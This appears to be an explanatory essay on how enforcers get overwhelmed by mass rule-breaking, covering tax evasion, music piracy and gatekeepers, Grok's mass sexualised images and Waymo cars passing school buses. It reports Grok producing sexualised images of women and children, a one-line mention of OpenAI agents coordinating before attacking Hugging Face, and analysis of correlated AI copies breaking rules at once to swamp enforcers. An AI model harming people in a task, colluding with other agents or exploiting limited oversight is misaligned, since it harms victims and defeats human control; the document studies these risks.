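Before people filed the next year's returns, the authority sent some of them letters threatening an audit. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said half of the recipients would face one. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters led people to report more of the income that third parties did not report, and that the response was larger when the stated risk was higher. People audited the previous year also reported more. Danes therefore respond to the risk of detection, and their low overall evasion rate depends heavily on how little of their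 income they can hide.

Misreporting in the United States follows the same pattern. The first and last figures below are from Johnson's article, and the other two are from the IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016.

| Type of income | What third parties do | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Report it and withhold tax | 1% |
| Interest, dividends and pensions | Report most of it | 6% |
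| Capital gains and partnership income | Report some of it | 15% |
| Sole-proprietor, farm and rental income | Report little or none | 55% |

Some of this misreporting is accidental. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that deliberate fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of all the tax people owe.

The IRS received about 4.5 billion reports from third parties in fiscal year 2025, and its computers compare them with tax returns. An employee who leaves out wages is therefore far more likely to be caught than the audit rate suggests. The ordinary penalty is 20% of the understated tax, so omitting wages loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 83%. The IRS may have no third-party report of the decorator's cash to compare with the return.

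Matching still needs staff, so evaders could swamp it too. The IRS closed 987,460 cases in its main matching programme in fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. It could not pursue tens of millions of employees if they all left their wages off their returns, but withholding would have collected most of the tax before they filed. Withheld income tax and payroll taxes made up about $3.5 trillion of the $5.3 trillion the IRS collected in 2025. An employee usually needs the employer's cooperation to avoid tax on wages.

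### When evaders crowd out auditors in Italy

Swamping remains possible where only an audit can reveal the income. Galbiati and Zanella (2012), in *The tax evasion social multiplier*, looked for it among small businesses and self-employed professionals in Italy. In their model, each local tax office has limited audit resources, so when some people in an area hide more income, the others are less likely to be caught.

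One study used audit records from the late 1980s to compare how much hidden income varied between areas with how much it varied among people in the same area. If everyone decided independently, individual differences would mostly cancel out in each area's average. The averages differed more than that, as would be expected if one person's evasion makes evasion safer for others.

Galbiati and Zanella estimated a multiplier of about 3. If a change initially led people to hide an extra 100 million lire, the total increase would be about 300 million once they had all responded to the lower risk. This feedback is much stronger than in the estimates for American crime, which gave multipliers of about 1.3 for violent crime and 1.7 for murder, but it is still too weak for evasion to keep growing.

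This is the closest that tax research has come to measuring swamping, but the evidence is indirect. Galbiati and Zanella inferred the feedback from differences between areas and did not observe evasion spreading. Local customs, the quality of officials, or people imitating their neighbours for reasons unrelated to audits could create similar differences. The multiplier also describes a short-run effect, which would shrink if the authority sent more auditors to areas with more evasion.

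### What an audit yields

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) compares what the IRS spent on audits of returns for 2010 to 2014 with what it collected. Each dollar spent brought in an average of $2.17 directly. For the richest 0.1% of taxpayers, it brought in about $6.30, because the additional tax more than made up for the higher cost of their more complicated audits. These figures leave out later effects, though an audit can affect tax payments long after it ends.

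They then used audits that the IRS had assigned at random to see what people paid afterwards. Over the next 14 years, the increase in tax payments was at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. Including this increase, a dollar spent on auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes returned more than $12. If the same ratio applied to the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue in 2025, the government would eventually lose more than $10 billion in later tax payments as well.

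People may pay more after an audit because they fear another or because they have learned how to apply the rules. The effect depends on what the auditor finds. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) found that self-employed Americans reported more income after an audit that led to extra tax, but less after one that did not. People whose evasion goes undetected in an audit may conclude that audits are less dangerous than they had thought.

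Neither study counted the effect on people who never faced an audit. In Austria, inspections led neighbours to pay their broadcasting fees, and Italy's multiplier implies that each evader who stops leaves more capacity to audit the rest. An extra audit could therefore be worth more than Boning and colleagues estimated, although nobody has measured how much more in the United States.

### Conscience and the fear of being caught

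Americans correctly report about 45% of the income on which the IRS receives little or no information from third parties. Third-party reporting does not explain this compliance. Many people may pay because they think they should, a motive economists call tax morale. Others may overestimate the risk of an audit.

A German church tax helps separate the two motives. Protestants in Bavaria owed a small local tax that the church had never enforced, so they had no reason to fear a penalty. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that about a fifth of them paid at least what they owed. Telling people that the church would check their payments increased compliance. Morale was thus enough for a substantial minority, but most people did not pay without enforcement. They might have felt a stronger duty to pay a tax that funded roads and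 schools, but they would also have saved far more by evading a larger tax.

Experiments with letters also suggest that the risk of an audit influences what people declare more than moral appeals do. In Minnesota in the 1990s, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian warned randomly chosen taxpayers that the state would closely examine their next return. Low- and middle-income taxpayers reported more, especially if they had business income, but high-income taxpayers reported less, perhaps because they treated the audit as a negotiation. Letters that appealed to conscience or said that most people paid honestly had little effect.

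Moral and social appeals seem to work better on people who have already declared what they owe. Hallsworth, List and colleagues tested messages in letters to Britons who were late paying in *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (2017). Telling recipients that nine in ten people paid on time, and that they were in the small minority yet to pay, raised the share who paid within about three weeks by about five percentage points. But these people already knew the tax authority had a record of their debt, so the experiment shows that social pressure can speed up payment, not that it can replace detection.

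### Britain's poll tax

Britain's poll tax had neither withholding nor much public support. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced it in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in April 1990 to replace a local property tax. Almost every adult in an area owed the same amount, about £360 a year on average in England, though students and the poorest people owed only a fifth of the full charge. Many people thought it unfair that a cleaner had to pay as much as a millionaire.

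Councils could easily tell who on their registers had not paid, but collecting the money was difficult because they had to pursue each person separately. Campaigners urged people to refuse to pay and to contest their cases in court, partly to use up the courts' time. In June 1990, magistrates on the Isle of Wight threw out nearly 2,000 of the first cases in England because the council had not given people enough notice.

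Campaigners estimated that about 17 million people had not paid during the first year in England and Wales, though this probably included many who were only late. Councils eventually took millions of people to court. Magistrates often approved hundreds of cases at a sitting, but their orders only let councils start collecting, for example by taking money from wages or sending bailiffs. Courts imprisoned a tiny fraction of non-payers, including the Labour MP Terry Fields, who received a 60-day sentence in 1991.

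Swamping cannot explain how the refusal began, because people had stopped paying before the courts became overloaded. Some objected to the tax and others could not afford it. The small risk of punishment may have encouraged more people to join them and made it easier to keep refusing.

John Major's government announced in March 1991 that it would abolish the poll tax. In the meantime, it raised value-added tax from 15% to 17.5% to cut each person's bill by £140. A new council tax, based mainly on home values, replaced the poll tax in 1993. Scottish councils were still pursuing old debts in 2015, when the Scottish Parliament ended collection with about £425 million unpaid.

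In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (2023), Besley, Jensen and Persson used council records to track unpaid local tax before, during and after the poll tax. The unpaid share rose from a few per cent under the old property tax to more than 10% under the poll tax. It fell after the council tax was introduced but stayed above its earlier level for years, especially where many people had refused to pay the poll tax.

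In Britain, a temporary shock had a lasting effect, which was missing from the evidence on Colombia. The effect could reflect a weaker sense of duty, a lower perceived risk of punishment, or councils still busy with old cases. But non-payment gradually declined, so the poll tax does not seem to have moved Britain to a second stable level of evasion. The refusal did not need to last to succeed, because the government gave up the tax within three years of introducing it in England. If American employees refused to pay income tax, their employers would usually have already sent most of the money to the IRS.

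## Music file sharing and the move from users to gatekeepers

When people began copying songs over the internet, record companies had no equivalent of an employer who could withhold payment in advance. From 2003 to 2008, the US industry sued individual copiers. It later put more pressure on gatekeepers, which are third parties, such as internet providers, that can refuse cooperation violators need.

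### Thirty thousand cases against twenty million users

File-sharing programs let people copy songs from one another's computers. Investigators for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) used the same programs to find people who were offering songs, noted their internet addresses and obtained their names from internet providers. On 8 September 2003, the industry sued a first group of 261 users. They included a 12-year-old girl living in public housing, who had to apologise publicly and pay $2,000.

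The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the lawsuits, counted at least 30,000 people whom the music industry had sued, settled with or threatened in five years (EFF 2008). Most of those sued settled for between $3,000 and $11,000 because hiring a lawyer usually cost more.

More than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing programs in early 2004, according to a survey estimate that EFF considered conservative. If that number stayed the same, 6,000 cases a year meant an average yearly risk of 0.03% per user, or about one in 3,300. The expected sanction was therefore $0.90 to $3.30 a year, when a song on Apple's iTunes store cost $0.99. People who offered many songs faced a higher risk.

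Suppose buying the music would have cost a typical user $100 a year. With $3,000 settlements, the car park formula gives a tipping point of 3,000 × 6,000 / 100, or 180,000 users. To deter 20 million, each settlement would have had to exceed $333,000. Even the first jury verdict, which ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, was smaller. The judge threw out the verdict on grounds other than its size and urged Congress to lower the penalties. An appeals court restored the award in 2012.

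### Whether the lawsuits reduced sharing

In surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, the share of internet users who admitted downloading music fell from 29% in March 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Pew's researchers acknowledged that the lawsuits might have made people less willing to admit downloading. Computer scientists in California who measured internet traffic from 2002 to 2004 found no decline. BigChampagne, a company that monitored the networks, found that their traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

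EFF concluded that the campaign had failed, but growth in file sharing alone does not show this, because fast home connections were spreading at the same time and sharing might have grown more without the lawsuits. Growth also seems to have slowed. BigChampagne counted about 10 million simultaneous users in May 2006 and an average of 9.35 million in 2007. In IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008), EFF lawyer Fred von Lohmann accepted that the lawsuits had deterred some people, though perhaps only from sharing in public.

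Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked more than 2,000 users as the industry announced its legal actions. The people who shared the most songs cut back the most, but plenty of music remained available. One person's copy can supply thousands of others, so downloaders may notice little difference even when far fewer people share songs.

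In December 2008, the RIAA announced that it had stopped filing new lawsuits against ordinary users, after about 35,000. It maintained that the lawsuits had taught the public that file sharing was illegal, but said it could now achieve more by working with internet providers. The campaign was also expensive and unpopular. A Sony executive had called it a "money pit", and EMI, one of the four largest record companies, had threatened to cut its funding for the industry's international trade group.

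### When gatekeepers can replace punishment

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. His cases included accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire immigrants without permission to work. He thought that gatekeeper liability was likely to succeed only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
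2. Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for alternatives.
4. The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

If these conditions hold, an authority with little capacity can avoid swamping because it has to supervise only the gatekeepers. It might be able to sue ten internet providers, but it could never sue 20 million users. The strategy fails if violators find a route the gatekeepers don't control. It can also do harm if gatekeepers block too much, which is likely when they are penalized heavily for letting a violator through but not for turning away someone innocent.

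The record industry had already tried using universities this way. In the year from February 2007, it sent 160 universities more than 5,400 letters offering students settlements of around $3,000. It asked the universities to pass the letters on. Stanford forwarded them and charged students up to $1,000 for repeated complaints. The universities of Wisconsin, Maine and Kansas refused to forward them. The University of Central Arkansas designed its network so nobody could trace an IP address to a student.

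### File-sharing services and websites

Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, kept a central index of the songs its users offered. Record companies could therefore stop the whole network by suing one company, and Napster shut down in 2001. Users moved to services such as Kazaa and LimeWire, and later to BitTorrent. Many newer networks had no central index, so they could keep running without the company that wrote the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought most computer science undergraduates could build a new file-sharing program within a few weeks.

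Closing a file-sharing service has more effect if the service stores the files itself. In January 2012, the US government shut down Megaupload, a site that held users' files on its own servers. Danaher and Smith (*Gone in 60 Seconds*, 2014) estimated that two film studios' digital sales and rentals then rose by 6.5% to 8.5% across 12 countries.

The United States relies mainly on notice and takedown for companies that host or link to material. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a website is protected from damages if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. Copyright owners can therefore easily act against millions of files without a lawsuit, but users can upload a file again elsewhere.

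The notice-and-takedown system also encourages websites to remove too much, because they risk losing their legal protection if they ignore a valid complaint but usually lose little by obeying a mistaken one. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million requests. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that did not match the work in the complaint, and more than a quarter raised questions about their validity.

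### Warnings from internet providers

Households can't switch internet providers as easily as they switch websites, which makes providers more promising gatekeepers. France passed a law in 2009 that gave people two warnings before they risked losing their internet connection. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher et al., 2014) compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries and found that the law raised sales of songs by 22.5% and of albums by 25%. But Arnold and colleagues surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found no effect on whether they infringed. Courts ordered only one disconnection before the government abolished that penalty in 2013, so any effect must have come mostly from the warnings, as with the rarely enforced writs in Lima.

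In the United States, five large internet providers did not begin a joint programme of up to six warnings until 2013. It ended in 2017, when the film studios' trade group said the programme could not deal with persistent infringers.

Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 infringement notices in about two years from investigators for Sony and other record companies, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Under its own system, Cox warned subscribers after a second notice, suspended them after further ones, and could end their service after 13. It did so for only 32 subscribers, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

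Cox could evidently disconnect subscribers who infringed copyright, but it had little reason to lose paying customers over someone else's copyright. The company replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Some of the subscribers it warned or suspended may have stopped, but others may have started hiding their IP addresses from the investigators.

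### Cox v. Sony

A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for infringements of 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement, because it had kept serving people it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and reversed the appeals court's decision on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined the main opinion, by Clarence Thomas.

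Under that opinion, a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that its service has no other substantial or commercially significant use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Thomas acknowledged that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide" because so many people infringe, but did not accept this as a reason to hold Cox liable.

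A separate rule still makes a company liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. The appeals court had already rejected a claim against Cox under this rule because Cox received no direct financial benefit from the infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. She would have left room to hold providers liable for aiding and abetting in other cases, according to Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*. She also argued that the ruling makes part of the DMCA obsolete, the National Law Review reports. The act protects providers that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider with no realistic risk of liability does not need that protection and so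 has no incentive to keep the policy.

Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, replied that Congress had meant the DMCA to give companies a safe option while courts worked out who was liable, not to define liability. Their reading of the law is reasonable but does not answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. They found the ruling less clear for hosting sites such as YouTube. Courts had held such sites liable if they ignored notices about specific files, and the sites may now argue that they did not intend the infringement.

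In April 2026, record companies dropped similar lawsuits seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). The Supreme Court also set aside a $46.7 million verdict against another provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider it. In Kraakman's terms, US providers can still act as gatekeepers by cutting off customers who infringe, but copyright law now gives them much less reason to do so.

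### Blocking websites

Courts could also order providers to block particular sites, so that providers no longer have to decide which customers to cut off. After the Cox ruling, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis began drafting a joint bill to allow such orders against foreign piracy sites, according to PYMNTS.

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites for years, which let Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang (2020) compare small and large waves of blocking in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. When providers blocked a single site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users went to other piracy sites or used tools that hid their location, rather than turning to legal services. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7% to 12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar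 results.

Users could easily get around the blocking of one site, but blocking dozens at once made piracy inconvenient enough to change some people's behaviour. These figures are for films and television. They compare heavier users of the blocked sites with lighter users and non-users, and the comparison depends on the two groups otherwise following similar trends.

Mistakes also do more harm when blocking is faster and broader. In October 2024, Italy's system for quickly blocking pirated football broadcasts cut off access to part of Google Drive, which people use to store ordinary documents.

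### The banks behind spam

Payments can be a better point of control because a seller may find it much harder to replace a bank than a website. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced how sellers of medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software made money from spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses over three months, grouped the sites by operator, and bought goods from some of them. The purchases showed which banks received the money.

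Spammers could register new web addresses cheaply and move to new servers within hours. But just three banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. To change banks, a seller had to pay set-up fees, find a bank willing to take the risk and often wait days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that banks issuing cards to Western customers could refuse certain payments to the few banks serving the spammers.

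This was at first only a proposal, but a 2012 follow-up, *Priceless*, examined what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed many sellers' accounts, and some sellers struggled to find replacements. Others began screening their customers to keep investigators out.

Payments therefore came close to meeting Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers have few alternatives. Blocking payments would have been much less useful against early file sharers, who generally paid nobody for the music. Card companies can also cut off lawful activity. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published leaked US diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of a crime.

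### Making legal music cheaper

Licensed streaming made it cheaper and easier to comply, rather than riskier to violate. Spotify came to the United States in 2011 and offered a large catalogue free with advertisements, or without them for about $10 a month. If the legal option is only $1 a year worse for a user than piracy, counting both money and trouble, the tipping point for 6,000 lawsuits and $3,000 settlements rises from 180,000 users to 18 million. No punishment is necessary if the legal option is no worse than piracy.

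*As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) found that Spotify reduced piracy but also replaced some song purchases, so its effect on industry revenue was roughly neutral at first. US recorded music revenue, not adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, then rose to $17.7 billion in 2024, with 84% of the 2024 total coming from streaming. The timing suggests that an attractive legal service helped the industry more than the lawsuits had, though smartphones and faster mobile connections also made people more willing to pay.

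### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the resulting images publicly. xAI also owned X, so the same company controlled the chatbot and the network where the images spread.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* is the source for the total number of images in the group's estimate.

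| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

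The lower figure is a cautious minimum. The higher one covers men and children too, and includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both estimates relied on AI models to classify the images, and neither established how many showed real people who had not consented.

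Police could not have investigated that many requests in nine days, but xAI could refuse them all by changing Grok. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said that nobody could use Grok's account on the platform to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then refused most requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People could also still generate sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website.

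xAI had more control than most gatekeepers, but mixed incentives. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle also found that X's three annual reports to the EU on the risks of its service had never assessed Grok.

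In January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, both temporarily. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If serious violations continue, Ofcom can also ask a court to order other gatekeepers to act, with payment providers and advertisers withdrawing their services or internet providers blocking the site.

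In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet issued even a provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom also cannot pursue the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation.

In July 2026, Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The European Commission's investigation of X was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for creating fake nude images took effect. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed another rule when regulators had yet to enforce the one that already applied to X.

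## One driving system in thousands of cars: Waymo and stopped school buses

xAI could change what Grok did for every user by changing one model. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has similar control over its cars, because thousands of them run the same driving software. In the autumn of 2025, one software release made the whole fleet more likely to break a traffic law.

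### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting students off, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet had about 2,000 cars that together drove two million miles a week, and similar incidents had probably already happened.

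Austin, Texas, had better records because its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours every morning and afternoon, but Waymo did not agree.

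Human drivers illegally pass school buses far more often, an estimated 42 million times a year in the US, according to a survey cited by Education Week (2026). NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's district had sent out more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of the total. That share does not show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, because the comparison would also require knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA asked Waymo for in December.

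### The fault and the fix

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on.

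All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault. Waymo's engineers identified it in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, but knew of no collisions. Some of the five later violations in Austin may therefore have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after updating every car. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

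According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in early December but recorded two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the total was 24.

At least one of these incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

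The investigators later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during the first investigation happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

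Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect later improvements, though schools were also closed for part of that time. The company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

### Why the same average can hide a different risk

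Two dozen violations did not swamp a district that deals with about 7,000 a year, but the case shows how a large number of violators could appear at once. The software in each Waymo car was a copy, or one running process, of the same model. Copies of one model have correlated dispositions, meaning that they tend to respond to similar situations in the same way without agreeing to do so.

Suppose that 10,000 copies face the same opportunity to break a rule, each has a 1% chance of doing so, and the authority can punish 200 violations. On average, 100 copies break the rule. If they act independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. More than 200 violations would be more than ten standard deviations above the average, which in practice never happens.

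If all the copies respond identically, none of them violates on 99 occasions out of 100, and all 10,000 do on the remaining one. The average is still 100. Between these extremes, with N copies, a chance p of violating and a correlation ρ between any two copies, the standard deviation is

√[Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)].

| Correlation (ρ) | Average violators | Standard deviation | Chance that more than 200 violate | Average number when that happens |
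|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | practically zero | – |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 14% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 12% | 730 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 1% | 10,000 |

For the two middle rows, the values in the last two columns assume the standard beta-binomial model, in which the chance of violating varies between occasions but is the same for every copy on a given occasion.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between copies would overwhelm the authority on about one occasion in seven. Stronger correlation makes such occasions rarer but much worse. The authority could cut its capacity to 150 and still cope if the copies were independent, but if they were identical it would need a capacity of 10,000 to punish every violation on the occasion when they all violate. A developer that tested one copy at a time could not detect the correlation, because it would find a violation rate of about 1% in every row.

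### Kleiman's exception

Kleiman conceded that even an orderly car park is "vulnerable to co-ordinated violation", but thought this unlikely among commuters, who would have to "hold a meeting or form a conspiracy".

A situation that leads one copy of a model to break a rule is likely to have the same effect on the other copies, so many can break it at once without communicating. Agents can also communicate, as OpenAI's did before some of them attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

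Correlation may also change what counts as a good choice. A commuter in the orderly car park expects to be the only violator and to pay $30. If all 1,000 cars instead run the same software and reliably make the same choice, the relevant comparison is between $10 per car if all comply and an expected $3 per car if all violate. Decision theorists disagree about whether an individual copy of the software should reason this way, since its choice does not cause the others' choices. The company that writes the software does not face this problem, because it chooses for all 1,000 cars.

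### How alike copies are in practice

Every recalled Waymo car had the same fault, but a car could pass a stopped school bus only when it met one, and different cars met buses at different times. Copies that share a disposition commit violations all at once only if many of them also face the same situation at the same time.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 created such a situation. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog, and that some of the waiting cars had added to the congestion. The incident shows how one event can make many copies of a driving system need the same limited human staff at once, though it was not a wave of violations.

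Copies of a language model can behave more differently from one another than the cars did, because their users give them different instructions and documents and the software usually picks each word partly at random. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a model does.

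An older test gives a rough idea of how much variation remains when the task is the same. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop. It completed about 61% of requests on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been 2% if the attempts had been independent, and 61% if attempts at the same request had always ended the same way. Runs of the model therefore varied, but they were far from independent because some requests were hard for all of them.

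Random sampling may add less variety than expected. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that encouraged varied answers. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

Different models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An authority therefore cannot assume that violations are independent just because several developers supply the models.

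These tests make a correlation of exactly zero implausible, although none of them measured rule-breaking, and agreement on a wrong answer is not the same quantity as ρ. The calculation shows that even a small correlation can cause trouble.

### Correcting every copy at once

The same uniformity makes violations easier to correct. A city would have to reach each of 3,067 human drivers to change their behaviour, whereas Waymo took 18 days from deciding on a fix to installing it in the last car.

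The authority can therefore deal with one developer instead of thousands of violators. On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo asking whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA's formal request of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), required the company to list every vehicle and incident, explain the causes and hand over video. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

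Ordinary fines would have given Waymo much less reason to act. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion article in School Transportation News, reports that a school-bus citation in Austin costs $300 and that only about 1% of drivers who receive one offend again. It also reports 25 violations by Waymo cars, for which the fines would have totaled $7,500. Counted as one driver, the fleet would be among Austin's worst repeat offenders. A citation doesn't change how a driverless car drives unless someone at the company responds by changing the software.

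Correcting the software at its source has a weakness that punishing individuals lacks, because a bad update also reaches every copy. The 20 August release created the school-bus fault. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software could let cars drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026).

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by updating a few copies first. If a company with 10,000 copies updates 100 first, a new fault can produce at most 100 violators until the company updates more. But a gradual rollout leaves an old fault in place for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix across the fleet, and citations that it linked to the original fault continued until three days before it finished.

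A fix can also miss part of the problem. The update dealt with one software error but could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Every car keeps whatever fault a fix misses, whereas other drivers may still improve when a fine fails to change one of them. The authority then has to find out why the fix failed, which can take a long time. NHTSA opened its second investigation almost a year after Waymo finished installing the update.

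The developer must also be willing to act, as the gatekeepers the record companies relied on had to be. Waymo updated its software but kept its cars running at school times. Pausing service at those times was the only measure that would have prevented these violations even if the update failed.

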